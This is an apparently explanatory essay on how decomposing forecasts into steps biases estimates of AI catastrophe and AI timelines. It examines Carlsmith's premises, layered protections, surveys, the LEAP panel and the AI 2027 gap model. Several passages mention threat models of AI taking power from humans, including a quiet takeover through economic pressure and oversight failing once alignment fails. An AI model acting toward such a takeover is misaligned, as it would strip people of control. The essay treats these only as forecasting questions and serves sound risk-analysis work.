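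This reluctance can make catastrophe look too unlikely when the questions list the steps required for it, and too likely when they list the steps required for safety. Suppose someone answers 60% to each of six questions. If catastrophe requires all six steps, its probability comes out at 0.6⁶, or about 5%. If safety requires all six, the probability of safety is about 5% and the probability of catastrophe is about 95%.

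Lifland made a similar argument by comparing the problem to a board game, where players often aim for a position from which they are likely to win. He wanted forecasters to ask how the world could reach a state in which nobody will ever release AI that takes power from humans. He thought Carlsmith's premises encourage people to picture one AI system and ask whether it would succeed, and that this leads them to forget how many developers there might be. If ten companies each independently have a 95% chance of avoiding a disastrous release, the chance that all ten avoid it is about 60%. The figure would be higher if the companies used the same safety methods or obeyed the same laws, because they would tend to succeed or fail together.

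Carlsmith agreed that this kind of stable state mattered but thought that forecasting a good future was too broad, because it would include people misusing safe AI, disappointing futures without any obvious catastrophe, and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland replied that forecasters could leave those out and still ask which states would be stable enough to prevent a takeover.

In his report, Carlsmith accepted that his method risked the multiple-stage fallacy, but he pointed out that a short argument or a direct estimate can hide how many things have to happen. A bias in one method therefore doesn't show that another is better.

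He tried to guard against the fallacy by rewriting the argument with three premises. He gave 65% to the AI becoming possible, 35% to safety being much harder, and 20% to the resulting AI causing a catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, slightly below the original 5.1%. He also wrote the three premises in terms of things turning out well. The world can avoid catastrophe because nobody can build the AI (35%), because someone can but safety isn't much harder (65% of the remaining cases), or because safety is harder but no catastrophe follows (80% of the cases still left). The total is

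0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80 = 95.4%

Halving the number of premises didn't raise Carlsmith's estimate, although one would expect it to if the length of the list had been lowering it. This is weak evidence, because Carlsmith deliberately kept his answers consistent and admitted that he had got used to thinking in six premises. The positive version also adds up several ways of escaping, any of which is enough, whereas Soares wanted a chain of successes that he thought were all needed for survival.

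Carlsmith said that his product was a lower bound and that he would add a percentage point or two for alternative routes. In a later discussion he guessed that these routes made up no more than half of the total risk, which would allow a total of about 10%. Participants in a workshop on his model described one such route, in which AI might take over quietly, through economic pressure or because people hand it more and more responsibility, without first doing $1 trillion of damage. They thought the model was biased towards optimism, but that switching to a chain biased towards pessimism would not solve the problem.

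One commenter on the report, who forecasts political events, defended splitting questions into steps. In the commenter's experience, people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, such as a war after a border clash, and considering each step usually lowers their estimate. The longest chain the commenter could remember using had four steps.

If all the numbers were right, a chain of steps leading to catastrophe and a chain leading to safety would give probabilities that add up to 100%, so forecasters can check their estimates by filling in both. If a forecaster's first chain gives a 5% chance of catastrophe and the second implies 60%, much of the difference comes from the wording, although the comparison doesn't show which number to change.

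### Protections that fail together

*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) discusses another chain, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. They list four layers of protection against AI destroying humanity: technical barriers that stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, a ban on research that does the same, harmless AI goals (alignment), and people's ability to detect and disable dangerous systems (oversight). AI destroys humanity only if all four layers fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

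Grossi argues that 50% is too low an estimate of the chance that oversight fails. People would probably use AI to oversee other AI, which works only if the overseeing AI is itself aligned. If half of oversight's 50% chance of success relies on aligned AI, that chance falls to 25% once alignment has failed. Oversight then fails 75% of the time, and the chance of destruction rises to 9.4%. Grossi describes this as an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%. If a third of oversight's chance of success relies on aligned AI and another third on a research ban, and both have failed, oversight fails 83% of the time and the chance of destruction is 10.4%.

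All three calculations use the same formula. The difference is that the 50% for oversight was supposed to be a conditional probability but, on Grossi's account, was an unconditional one. As with other correlated steps, this mistake makes the milestone, here a catastrophe, look too unlikely. The splits into halves and thirds are only illustrations, based on treating possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favor any of them.

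That assumption is a problem when the list might be incomplete. Adding a fifth layer for unknown protections, with a 50% chance of failing, lowers the original 6.25% to 3.1%. Adding four such layers instead lowers it to 0.4%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible way to put a number on the unknown part. He also notes that trying to use one layer can weaken another. For example, a failed attempt to ban AI research could leave people with outdated methods for controlling the AI that someone eventually builds.

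### Treating each premise as uncertain

Bates, a health economist, used Carlsmith's structure in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* and reached a much lower figure. He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Respondents answered six conditional questions similar to Carlsmith's, with no premise about dates because they assumed that someone invents AGI. They also directly estimated the chance that out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe.

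| Group | Direct estimate | Product of the group's average answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 42 respondents | 23.2% | 18.7% |
| The 14 experts | 39.1% | 29.6% |

The direct estimates are about a quarter to a third higher than the multiplied ones. Tversky and Kahneman reported a gap in the same direction, but this one may partly come from multiplying a group's averages, as with the superforecasters. Bates considered the two sets of figures roughly consistent.

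Bates then replaced the averages with a simulation. For each of the six premises, the computer picked one respondent's answer at random, then multiplied the six answers. After 5,000 repetitions, more than half of the products were below 3%, and his summary figure for all of them was 1.6%. His explanation was that one very low answer drags the whole product down, and high answers can't make up for it because multiplying by a probability never raises the product.

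This is true, but it doesn't mean that uncertainty makes a catastrophe less likely. Suppose there are two premises, and the right probability for each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median and geometric mean (the fourth root of their product) are both 9%. Their ordinary average is 25%, the same as averaging each premise to 50% and then multiplying.

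That always happens when the inputs are independent. If X and Y stand for the uncertain probabilities of two premises, and E means the expected value, or average over all the possibilities, then

E(X × Y) = E(X) × E(Y)

and the same holds for six premises. Spreading out the possible values of a premise without moving its average therefore lowers the typical product but leaves the expected one alone. The expected value is the right number for someone who has to bet. In 400 cases like the example, each combination would come up about 100 times, and the event would happen in roughly 1 + 9 + 9 + 81 of them, or 100 out of 400.

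A reader pointed out that the ordinary average of Bates's simulated products was 9.65%, six times his 1.6%. It is also only about half of 18.7%, although under the formula, simulation shouldn't change the average. The figures differ because Bates used the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. This method gives 18.7% when applied to the answers for each premise before multiplying, and 1.6% when applied to the products afterwards. In the two-premise example, it gives 25% if one averages first and 13% if one multiplies first.

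There is a reasonable case for averaging odds in this way when several people forecast the same event, and Bates defended his choice on those grounds. He also said that the spread of results mattered more to him than any single figure. He compared the situation to buying a house in an area where one electrician did dangerous work. The average house might have a 10% chance of catching fire each year, but each house has a chance of either 1% or 50%, so the buyer should find out who did the wiring. He is right that this information is worth seeking, but until the buyer has it, the insurance should still reflect the 10% risk.

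*'Dissolving' AI Risk* also acknowledges that the method breaks down if the premises are correlated. The simulation picks each answer from a different person, so it combines one respondent's optimism about safety with another's pessimism about losing control. If half the people in the example give 90% to both premises and the other half give 10% to both, their own products are 81% and 1%, which average 41% instead of 25%. Among Carlsmith's nine reviewers, mixing answers halves the average. The 9.65% is therefore probably lower than the average of the respondents' own products, and this part of the method does make a catastrophe look too unlikely.

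### Every task and every occupation

A survey can also describe an AI milestone in two ways and leave any splitting into steps to the respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In October 2023, some of them, chosen at random, forecast when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when machines could do the same for every occupation.

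| Milestone | People answering | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 774 | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The order makes little sense, because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Respondents were randomly assigned to a question, so a difference between the two groups is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 70 years. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

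Each date in the table is the year in which the average of the respondents' probability curves reached 50%, not the median of their answers. Grace and colleagues fitted each curve to one person's three answers. If 40% of respondents gave a milestone almost no chance this century, the average would reach 50% this century only if the other 60% gave it an average probability of about 83%. A fairly small change in the share of respondents this skeptical could therefore move the date by decades.

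Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People may also have thought of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. Or they may have answered when companies would actually replace workers, although both questions included the words "Think feasibility, not adoption". Even a review of AGI forecasts, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), makes this last mistake, describing the 2116 date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

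The remaining suggestion is that splitting the question affected the answers. Before forecasting when machines could replace workers in every occupation, people made the same forecast for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. No similar questions came before the one about tasks.

Grace and colleagues' explanations don't include a conjunction effect, which is an error in judging whether many things will all happen. The simplest version of this effect doesn't fit the answers. There are far more tasks than occupations, so someone who multiplied a moderate probability for each would have expected the tasks to take longer, but respondents expected them to take less time.

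A subtler version could fit. Neither milestone is reached until its hardest part is done, but a person who reads "every task" may think of a typical task, much as people in Bar-Hillel's experiment seemed to start from the chance of a single draw. Naming one of the last occupations to be automated makes the slow parts harder to overlook. If so, 2047 was too early, and listing occupations partly corrected it. But the list might instead have made people dwell on the most difficult jobs, which would make 2116 too late.

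Another result from the survey suggests that people did underestimate how long "every task" would take. Respondents also forecast 39 separate tasks, and they gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, or by 2050. That is three years after the date for every task, yet AI can't do every task before it can do one of them. The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because different people answered the two questions, and machines could in principle outperform every mathematician without solving a problem that had defeated them all. A cleaner test would ask two random groups the question about occupations, but ask only one group about specific jobs first.

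The survey also used two question formats. Half of the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the chance that it would be reached within fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years. For machines able to do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the group that named years and 34 in the group that gave probabilities. Nobody knows which is more accurate. But a product forecast always requires the chance of each step by a fixed date, so it repeats the format that makes AI look further off for every step.

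### The 2026 panel

The most recent large panel asked for a direct estimate of a milestone with several conditions attached. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth round of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, known as LEAP, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that does both of the following:

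- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The panel then forecast whether, before 2100, more than half of its members would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters on the panel also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

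These dates assume that the event happens, so reading 2050 as an even chance of AGI makes AGI look too near. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it happens at all gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with the overall chance reaching 50% in roughly 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two different questions.

The same calculation puts the superforecasters' probability of AGI by 2047 at about 40%. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument in 2023 gave AGI a 40% chance by 2070. The groups and definitions differed, so the 23-year difference is only a rough measure, but the dates in the 2023 survey of AI researchers also moved earlier.

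LEAP's definition is easier to meet than transformative AI in some ways, since it ignores physical work and allows AI to cost five times as much as a person. It is strict in other ways, since falling short in one occupation is enough to delay the milestone, though under the 90% threshold AI can fail at the hardest tenth of the tasks in each occupation. The definition also requires most of the panel to agree, so the forecast date will be later than AGI's actual arrival if experts are slow to recognize it, and earlier if they are easily impressed.

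The panel's members judged all of this at once. Like people in the experiments on compound events, they may have thought mainly about whether AI would become capable enough and given too little weight to the other conditions. If so, their date would be too early. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute post shows how easily conditions are left out. It summarizes the same milestone as the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This raises the standard of comparison from the 90th percentile to the top, but omits the cost limit, the need to succeed in every occupation and the agreement of the panel.

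## The AI 2027 model, which adds up the time for each gap

The LEAP panel judged a milestone with many conditions as a whole, while the AI 2027 forecasters split a narrower milestone into stages, estimated how many months each would take, and added them up. AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project released in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario of the following few years. As with any detailed story, most of its particulars are improbable. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving the goals that the story's AI develops a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. The model discussed here concerns only when a "superhuman coder" arrives, which the story puts in March 2027.

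### Seven gaps between a benchmark and a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic define a superhuman coder as an AI system that lets an AI company use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 agents for every human research engineer, each completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents don't need to choose which research to do or be able to do any other job, so this milestone is much easier to reach than transformative AI.

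The model starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which people and AI systems can compete. Human experts typically scored 0.66 after eight hours, and the best AI system scored about 0.6 in early 2025. The forecasters estimated when AI would reach 1.5, roughly the score they thought the best human could achieve. They then listed seven gaps between that point and a superhuman coder. The table gives the median number of months for each gap at the 2024 pace of progress, with Lifland's 80% range in brackets.

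| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing tasks that take people about a month | 18 (2–144) | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handling very large codebases | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 | 11 |
| Working from vague instructions, without tests to check the result | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 | 18.3 |
| Managing several connected projects | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specializing in an AI company's own work | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 | 2.4 |
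| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 43 | 33 | 75 |

Lifland's largest gap has the most supporting data. The research group METR measures an AI system's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the system can complete with a given reliability. Lifland guessed that AI would have a time horizon of about 2.5 hours when it reached the RE-Bench target. Going from there to 160 hours, a working month, takes six doublings, or 18 months at three months per doubling.

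The other estimates are rougher. For large codebases, Lifland estimated that the extra difficulty equalled about two doublings, or six months, and cut this to three months because the AI would not be improving at anything else at the same time. He then divided and multiplied the three months by six to get a range of 0.5 to 18 months.

Each gap begins where the previous one ends. Lifland gave connected projects only 1.4 months because he thought AI that had closed the earlier gaps would already have most of the necessary skills. Estimating a gap on the assumption that the earlier ones are closed is like using conditional probabilities in a product forecast, and it helps avoid counting the same difficulty twice.

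Finally, the model allows for AI speeding up its own development. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic thought 5.5 times. The speed-up grows gradually as the gaps close. If AI reached the RE-Bench target at the end of 2026, crossing 43 months' worth of gaps would take until mid-2030 at the 2024 pace, but only until mid-2029 at an average of 1.5 times that pace. The model also slows the growth of computing power from 2029, when companies may struggle to keep increasing their spending. Its median dates for a superhuman coder were December 2028 with Lifland's inputs, 2027 with Jurkovic's and 2032 with FutureSearch's.

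### Why the medians don't add up

The sums in the table are useful for comparing forecasters, but they are not the median time to close all seven gaps. The forecasters gave most gaps a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. A gap can't take less than zero months but might take many years, so the distribution has a long tail on the late side.

For a lognormal distribution with an 80% range from a to b,

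median = √(ab)

σ = ln(b/a) / 2.56

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

With a range of 0.5 to 18 months, the median is 3 months, σ is 1.4 and the mean is about 8 months. The mean depends heavily on how wide the forecaster makes the range. If Lifland had divided and multiplied the median by four instead of six, the median would still be 3 months but the mean would be 5.4 months. With a factor of ten, the mean would be 15 months.

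The most likely time, which equals the median times e^(−σ²), is even shorter: less than two weeks for this gap. For the six of Lifland's gaps with lognormal distributions (all except the first), the most likely times add up to 4 months, the medians to about 25 months and the means to 68 months. Someone who writes a scenario by repeatedly asking what will most likely happen next is in effect adding up the most likely times. One reader of AI 2027 pointed out that this makes the date systematically too early, even compared with the most likely date for the whole sequence.

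The median of the total usually falls between the sum of the medians and the sum of the means. Where it falls depends on whether long gaps tend to occur together. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the difficulties to be related, so they drew the gap lengths with a correlation of 0.7. The next table shows how correlation affects the total for six identical gaps, each with a median of 3 months and a range of 0.5 to 18 months. The correlation applies to the logarithms of the times, and the medians of the total are approximate.

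| Correlation between gaps | Mean total | Median total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 months | 35 months | 48 months |
| 0.7 | 48 months | 23 months | 89 months |
| 1 | 48 months | 18 months | 118 months |

Correlation between the gaps doesn't change the mean total time, because the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means. It widens the range because short gaps no longer offset long ones. It also lowers the median, because the total is very short when all the gaps are short together, while occasional very long totals keep the mean the same.

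Adding the medians gives the right median total when the gaps are perfectly correlated, but when they are independent it gives 18 months instead of about 35, which makes the milestone look much too near. The AI 2027 model avoids this mistake by simulating thousands of totals. For Lifland's six gaps at a correlation of 0.7, the median total is roughly 30 months, about five more than the sum of the medians. There is also more than a one in ten chance that those gaps take over ten years at the 2024 pace. The chance of such long delays helps explain why Lifland's 80% range for the superhuman coder ran from December 2025 to beyond 2050.

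The correlation of 0.7 is a guess. Too high a value makes the median date too early and the range too wide, while too low a value does the reverse.

### Longer gaps and missing ones

FutureSearch accepted the method but expected most of the gaps to take longer. Schwarz, who led its work, said that changing 20,000 lines in a codebase of 500,000 seemed different in kind from making smaller changes. To learn this, AI might need artificial training examples that would take time to create. FutureSearch also expected the cost of running AI to fall about tenfold a year, whereas Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends, had measured a median fall of about fiftyfold.

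The forecasters disagreed most about the gap for work without clear feedback. Schwarz argued that if a task takes a person six months, building an AI that can do it is unlikely to take much less than six months, because people need that long to produce examples or check the results. FutureSearch estimated that closing this gap would take 18.3 months, while Lifland estimated 6 and Jurkovic 3.

Later evidence partly supports FutureSearch. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a ratio of about 4. If time horizons double every four months, a 20-fold difference equals about 17 months of progress, and a fourfold difference equals 8 months.

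The comparison is loose because METR's tasks are not the vague assignments described in the model. The gap also widened because AI became unexpectedly good at easily checked work, and the same author now expects faster progress overall. So FutureSearch could be right about the size of the gap and still have predicted too late a date for the milestone.

FutureSearch's listed medians also don't quite fit the model. For the feedback gap, FutureSearch lists a range of 1.7 to 58 months and a median of 18.3, but a lognormal distribution with that range has a median of about 10 months. The medians calculated this way from all seven of its ranges add up to 55 months instead of 75, so the sums in the first table probably overstate FutureSearch's disagreement with Lifland.

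Another critic argued that the approach has a poor record because people often misjudge which abilities a job requires, then notice more gaps once AI closes the ones they listed. If this happened again, the model's forecast for a superhuman coder would be too early. One of the forecasters replied that it had been clearer with earlier benchmarks that passing them would still leave AI far from that level, but accepted chess as a warning, since people had once thought that playing it well would require general intelligence.

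The model includes a seventh gap to address this criticism, covering anything the other gaps leave out. It makes up 13% of Lifland's total, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's. Schwarz's main candidate for an unlisted difficulty was communication, since a team of agents has to divide up a project, choose an approach and combine the results.

Including a catch-all gap is better than leaving it out, but nobody has data on how large it should be. The fault-tree experiments suggest that people make such categories too small. If Lifland's catch-all gap had a median of 11 months instead of 5.5, the sum of his medians would rise only from 43 to 48 months. One overlooked obstacle that took three years would add far more.

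### What one critic found in the calculations

The blogger titotal published a long critique of the AI 2027 timelines in June 2025. The forecasters answered in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that December and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes.

titotal thought the model had too many parts for the small amount of data available. The forecasters agreed that simpler models are better when other things are equal. But they said they would have had to adjust for most of these factors by intuition anyway, and that writing them into the model made the adjustments visible.

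Some visible parts of the model had little effect on the forecast. The original document fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, which put the target score in 2026. The simulation used ranges that the forecasters had chosen by judgement rather than the curve itself, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. They defended the adjustment but admitted their explanation had been unclear. When titotal said the RE-Bench stage had no point, they wrote that they "basically agree", blamed a lack of time, and dropped it from their next model.

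titotal also objected to the way time horizons grew. In about 45% of Lifland's simulated runs, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the whole infinite series takes

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The forecasters replied that nobody should change the starting point alone, because less capable AI should also have a longer first doubling time. They defended the infinite time horizon by arguing that sufficiently advanced AI would outperform people on tasks of any length. But they had little basis for choosing 10%. With 8%, the series takes 56 months instead of 45, so a small change in one assumption can shift the date by as much as adding a long gap would.

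A coding error in the speed-up had a large effect too. In the group's simpler model, which extended the time-horizon trend without listing gaps, algorithms started out improving 1.1 times as fast as they would without AI and ended up improving 8.5 times as fast. The code took the geometric mean of these at the halfway point, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply the calculation only to the part above 1, which gives

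1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

Correcting this moved the simpler model's median nine months later. Together, this and the other corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The median in Lifland's version of the gap model moved less in its May 2025 revision, from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change in that revision added eight months by accounting for research becoming harder as people use up the easier ideas.

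These mistakes had made the milestone look too near, but none of them came from listing gaps or adding them up. titotal also argued that nobody should base life decisions on such a weakly supported model. The forecasters answered that people have to base those decisions on some view of the future, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". As titotal feared, detailed calculations can give a guess more authority than it deserves. But a reader could find and correct the nine-month error only because the forecasters had published their code, and a date based on intuition alone can't be checked that way.

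### Later dates from a model with fewer stages

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both AI 2027 models with a new one. Its forecast for full automation of coding was about three to five years later, in significant part because of a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. The new model no longer estimates the parts of the gap separately, but users can add a single allowance for everything that the time-horizon trend leaves out.

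The new model also forecasts a different milestone, the Automated Coder, which the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* defines as AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition does not require agents to work 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

One reader told the AI Futures Project that such a long delay had cost it some trust. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027, told a different reader that the team's median dates were already later than 2027 when it published the scenario. His median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030, while 2027 was the year they thought most likely. The median can be later than the most likely year because the distributions have long tails, but readers who took 2027 for the median would have expected the milestone too soon.

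Even without the separate gaps, the model was still complex. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa counted 33 parameters in it and built an alternative with eight. He objected that changing one parameter, which controls how much easier each doubling of the time horizon becomes, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

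Kwa's model ignores time horizons and follows the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. If that share is f and people must still do the rest, research speeds up by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − f)

Automating half the tasks doubles the speed of research, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. In the model, faster research and more computing power improve AI, which increases the share of tasks automated. The median date for 99% automation was late 2032.

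Kwa made several assumptions that push this date later, such as ruling out ever-faster growth in time horizons. But the model draws all its inputs independently, so it underestimates the chance of very late dates if slow automation and rapidly diminishing returns tend to occur together. Kwa spent only about 15 hours building and describing the model, and did not put much weight on the exact year.

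The table keeps these milestones apart. None of them includes physical work, so transformative AI could arrive considerably later than all of them.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland's gap model, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Median December 2028 |
| The same model, revised May 2025 | Superhuman coder | Median March 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Three to five years later than in the earlier models |
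| METR, February 2026 | AI can do 99% of AI research and development | Median late 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |

### How progress in 2026 changed the forecast

The AI Futures Project moved its dates later for most of 2025. In August 2026, it moved them slightly earlier. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) cites the group's estimate that events had moved 70–90% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, the superhuman coder that the scenario places in March 2027 would arrive between about June 2027 and January 2028.

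A figure like this depends on which measures are averaged. One critic pointed out that an earlier score of 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark results and data centre construction. The group estimated at the time that AI's speed-up of research had reached only 17% of the level in the scenario. That speed-up matters most to the forecast because it shortens every later stage.

By November, AI's speed-up of progress no longer seemed to lag behind the scenario. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times, which put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the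 most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

They responded by keeping only the simulated runs in which AI sped up progress that much. In those runs, the median date for AI that could replace a company's human researchers was February 2027. Simpler methods, such as extending the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI could automate, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They settled on 2027 as the likely year, barring a deliberate slowdown, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

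Filtering the runs gives a conditional probability. Runs with a large speed-up in 2026 tend to have other inputs that favour fast progress, so one observation shifts the forecast for every later stage. Filtering works only if the model links its parts correctly. A model that gave the observed result less than a 4% chance may be wrong, in which case the surviving runs are a poor guide. Lifland and colleagues looked for such errors but reached no firm conclusion. The simpler methods give some reassurance, although several use overlapping evidence about the same company and could share any errors in it.

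If the November forecast is right, the original gap model was closer than the December 2025 model that replaced it. Fixing the coding error was still the correct decision. The error made progress look too fast while other assumptions made it look too slow, and removing only one of two opposing biases can make a forecast less accurate.

### Scoring 18 months of forecasts

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with what happened. Most of his own come from LEAP, which he joined in August 2025.

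| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
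| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | AI 2027: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

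Nearly everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months typically took six to 18 months. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Todd rated AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, although progress was a little slower overall than it predicted.

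The seven failures in the table largely share a cause. AI began improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, and progress stayed on the new one. That single choice would have made a forecaster's predictions too slow on most of the benchmarks, so the seven failures are weaker evidence about general forecasting ability than seven independent ones would be.

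Todd also blamed his own misreading of benchmark scores. He hadn't fully appreciated that, at low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%.

Neither mistake involves decomposition. Most of the questions asked for a direct estimate of a score or a sum of money, and people still guessed too low. Multiplying the probabilities of steps can also make AI look too far off, so when a product forecast turns out too late, it is hard to tell whether the multiplication caused the error or the forecaster expected the slower trend, like everyone else. The success of AI 2027 is equally hard to interpret. AI 2027 split one milestone into gaps, but its forecasters also expected unusually fast progress, and they might have scored just as well with a direct estimate.

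A fair test would have the same people forecast the same milestone both ways, and the April 2025 document comes close. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was August 2027 when he extended the time-horizon trend, December 2028 when he added up the gaps, and 2030 when he also used his judgement to allow for everything the models left out. FutureSearch's final judgement was also later than its gap model's date, November 2033 compared with January 2032. If a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, Lifland's trend forecast will have been the most accurate of his three and his overall judgement the least. But the three forecasts share many assumptions, and the coding error in the trend calculation made its date too early.
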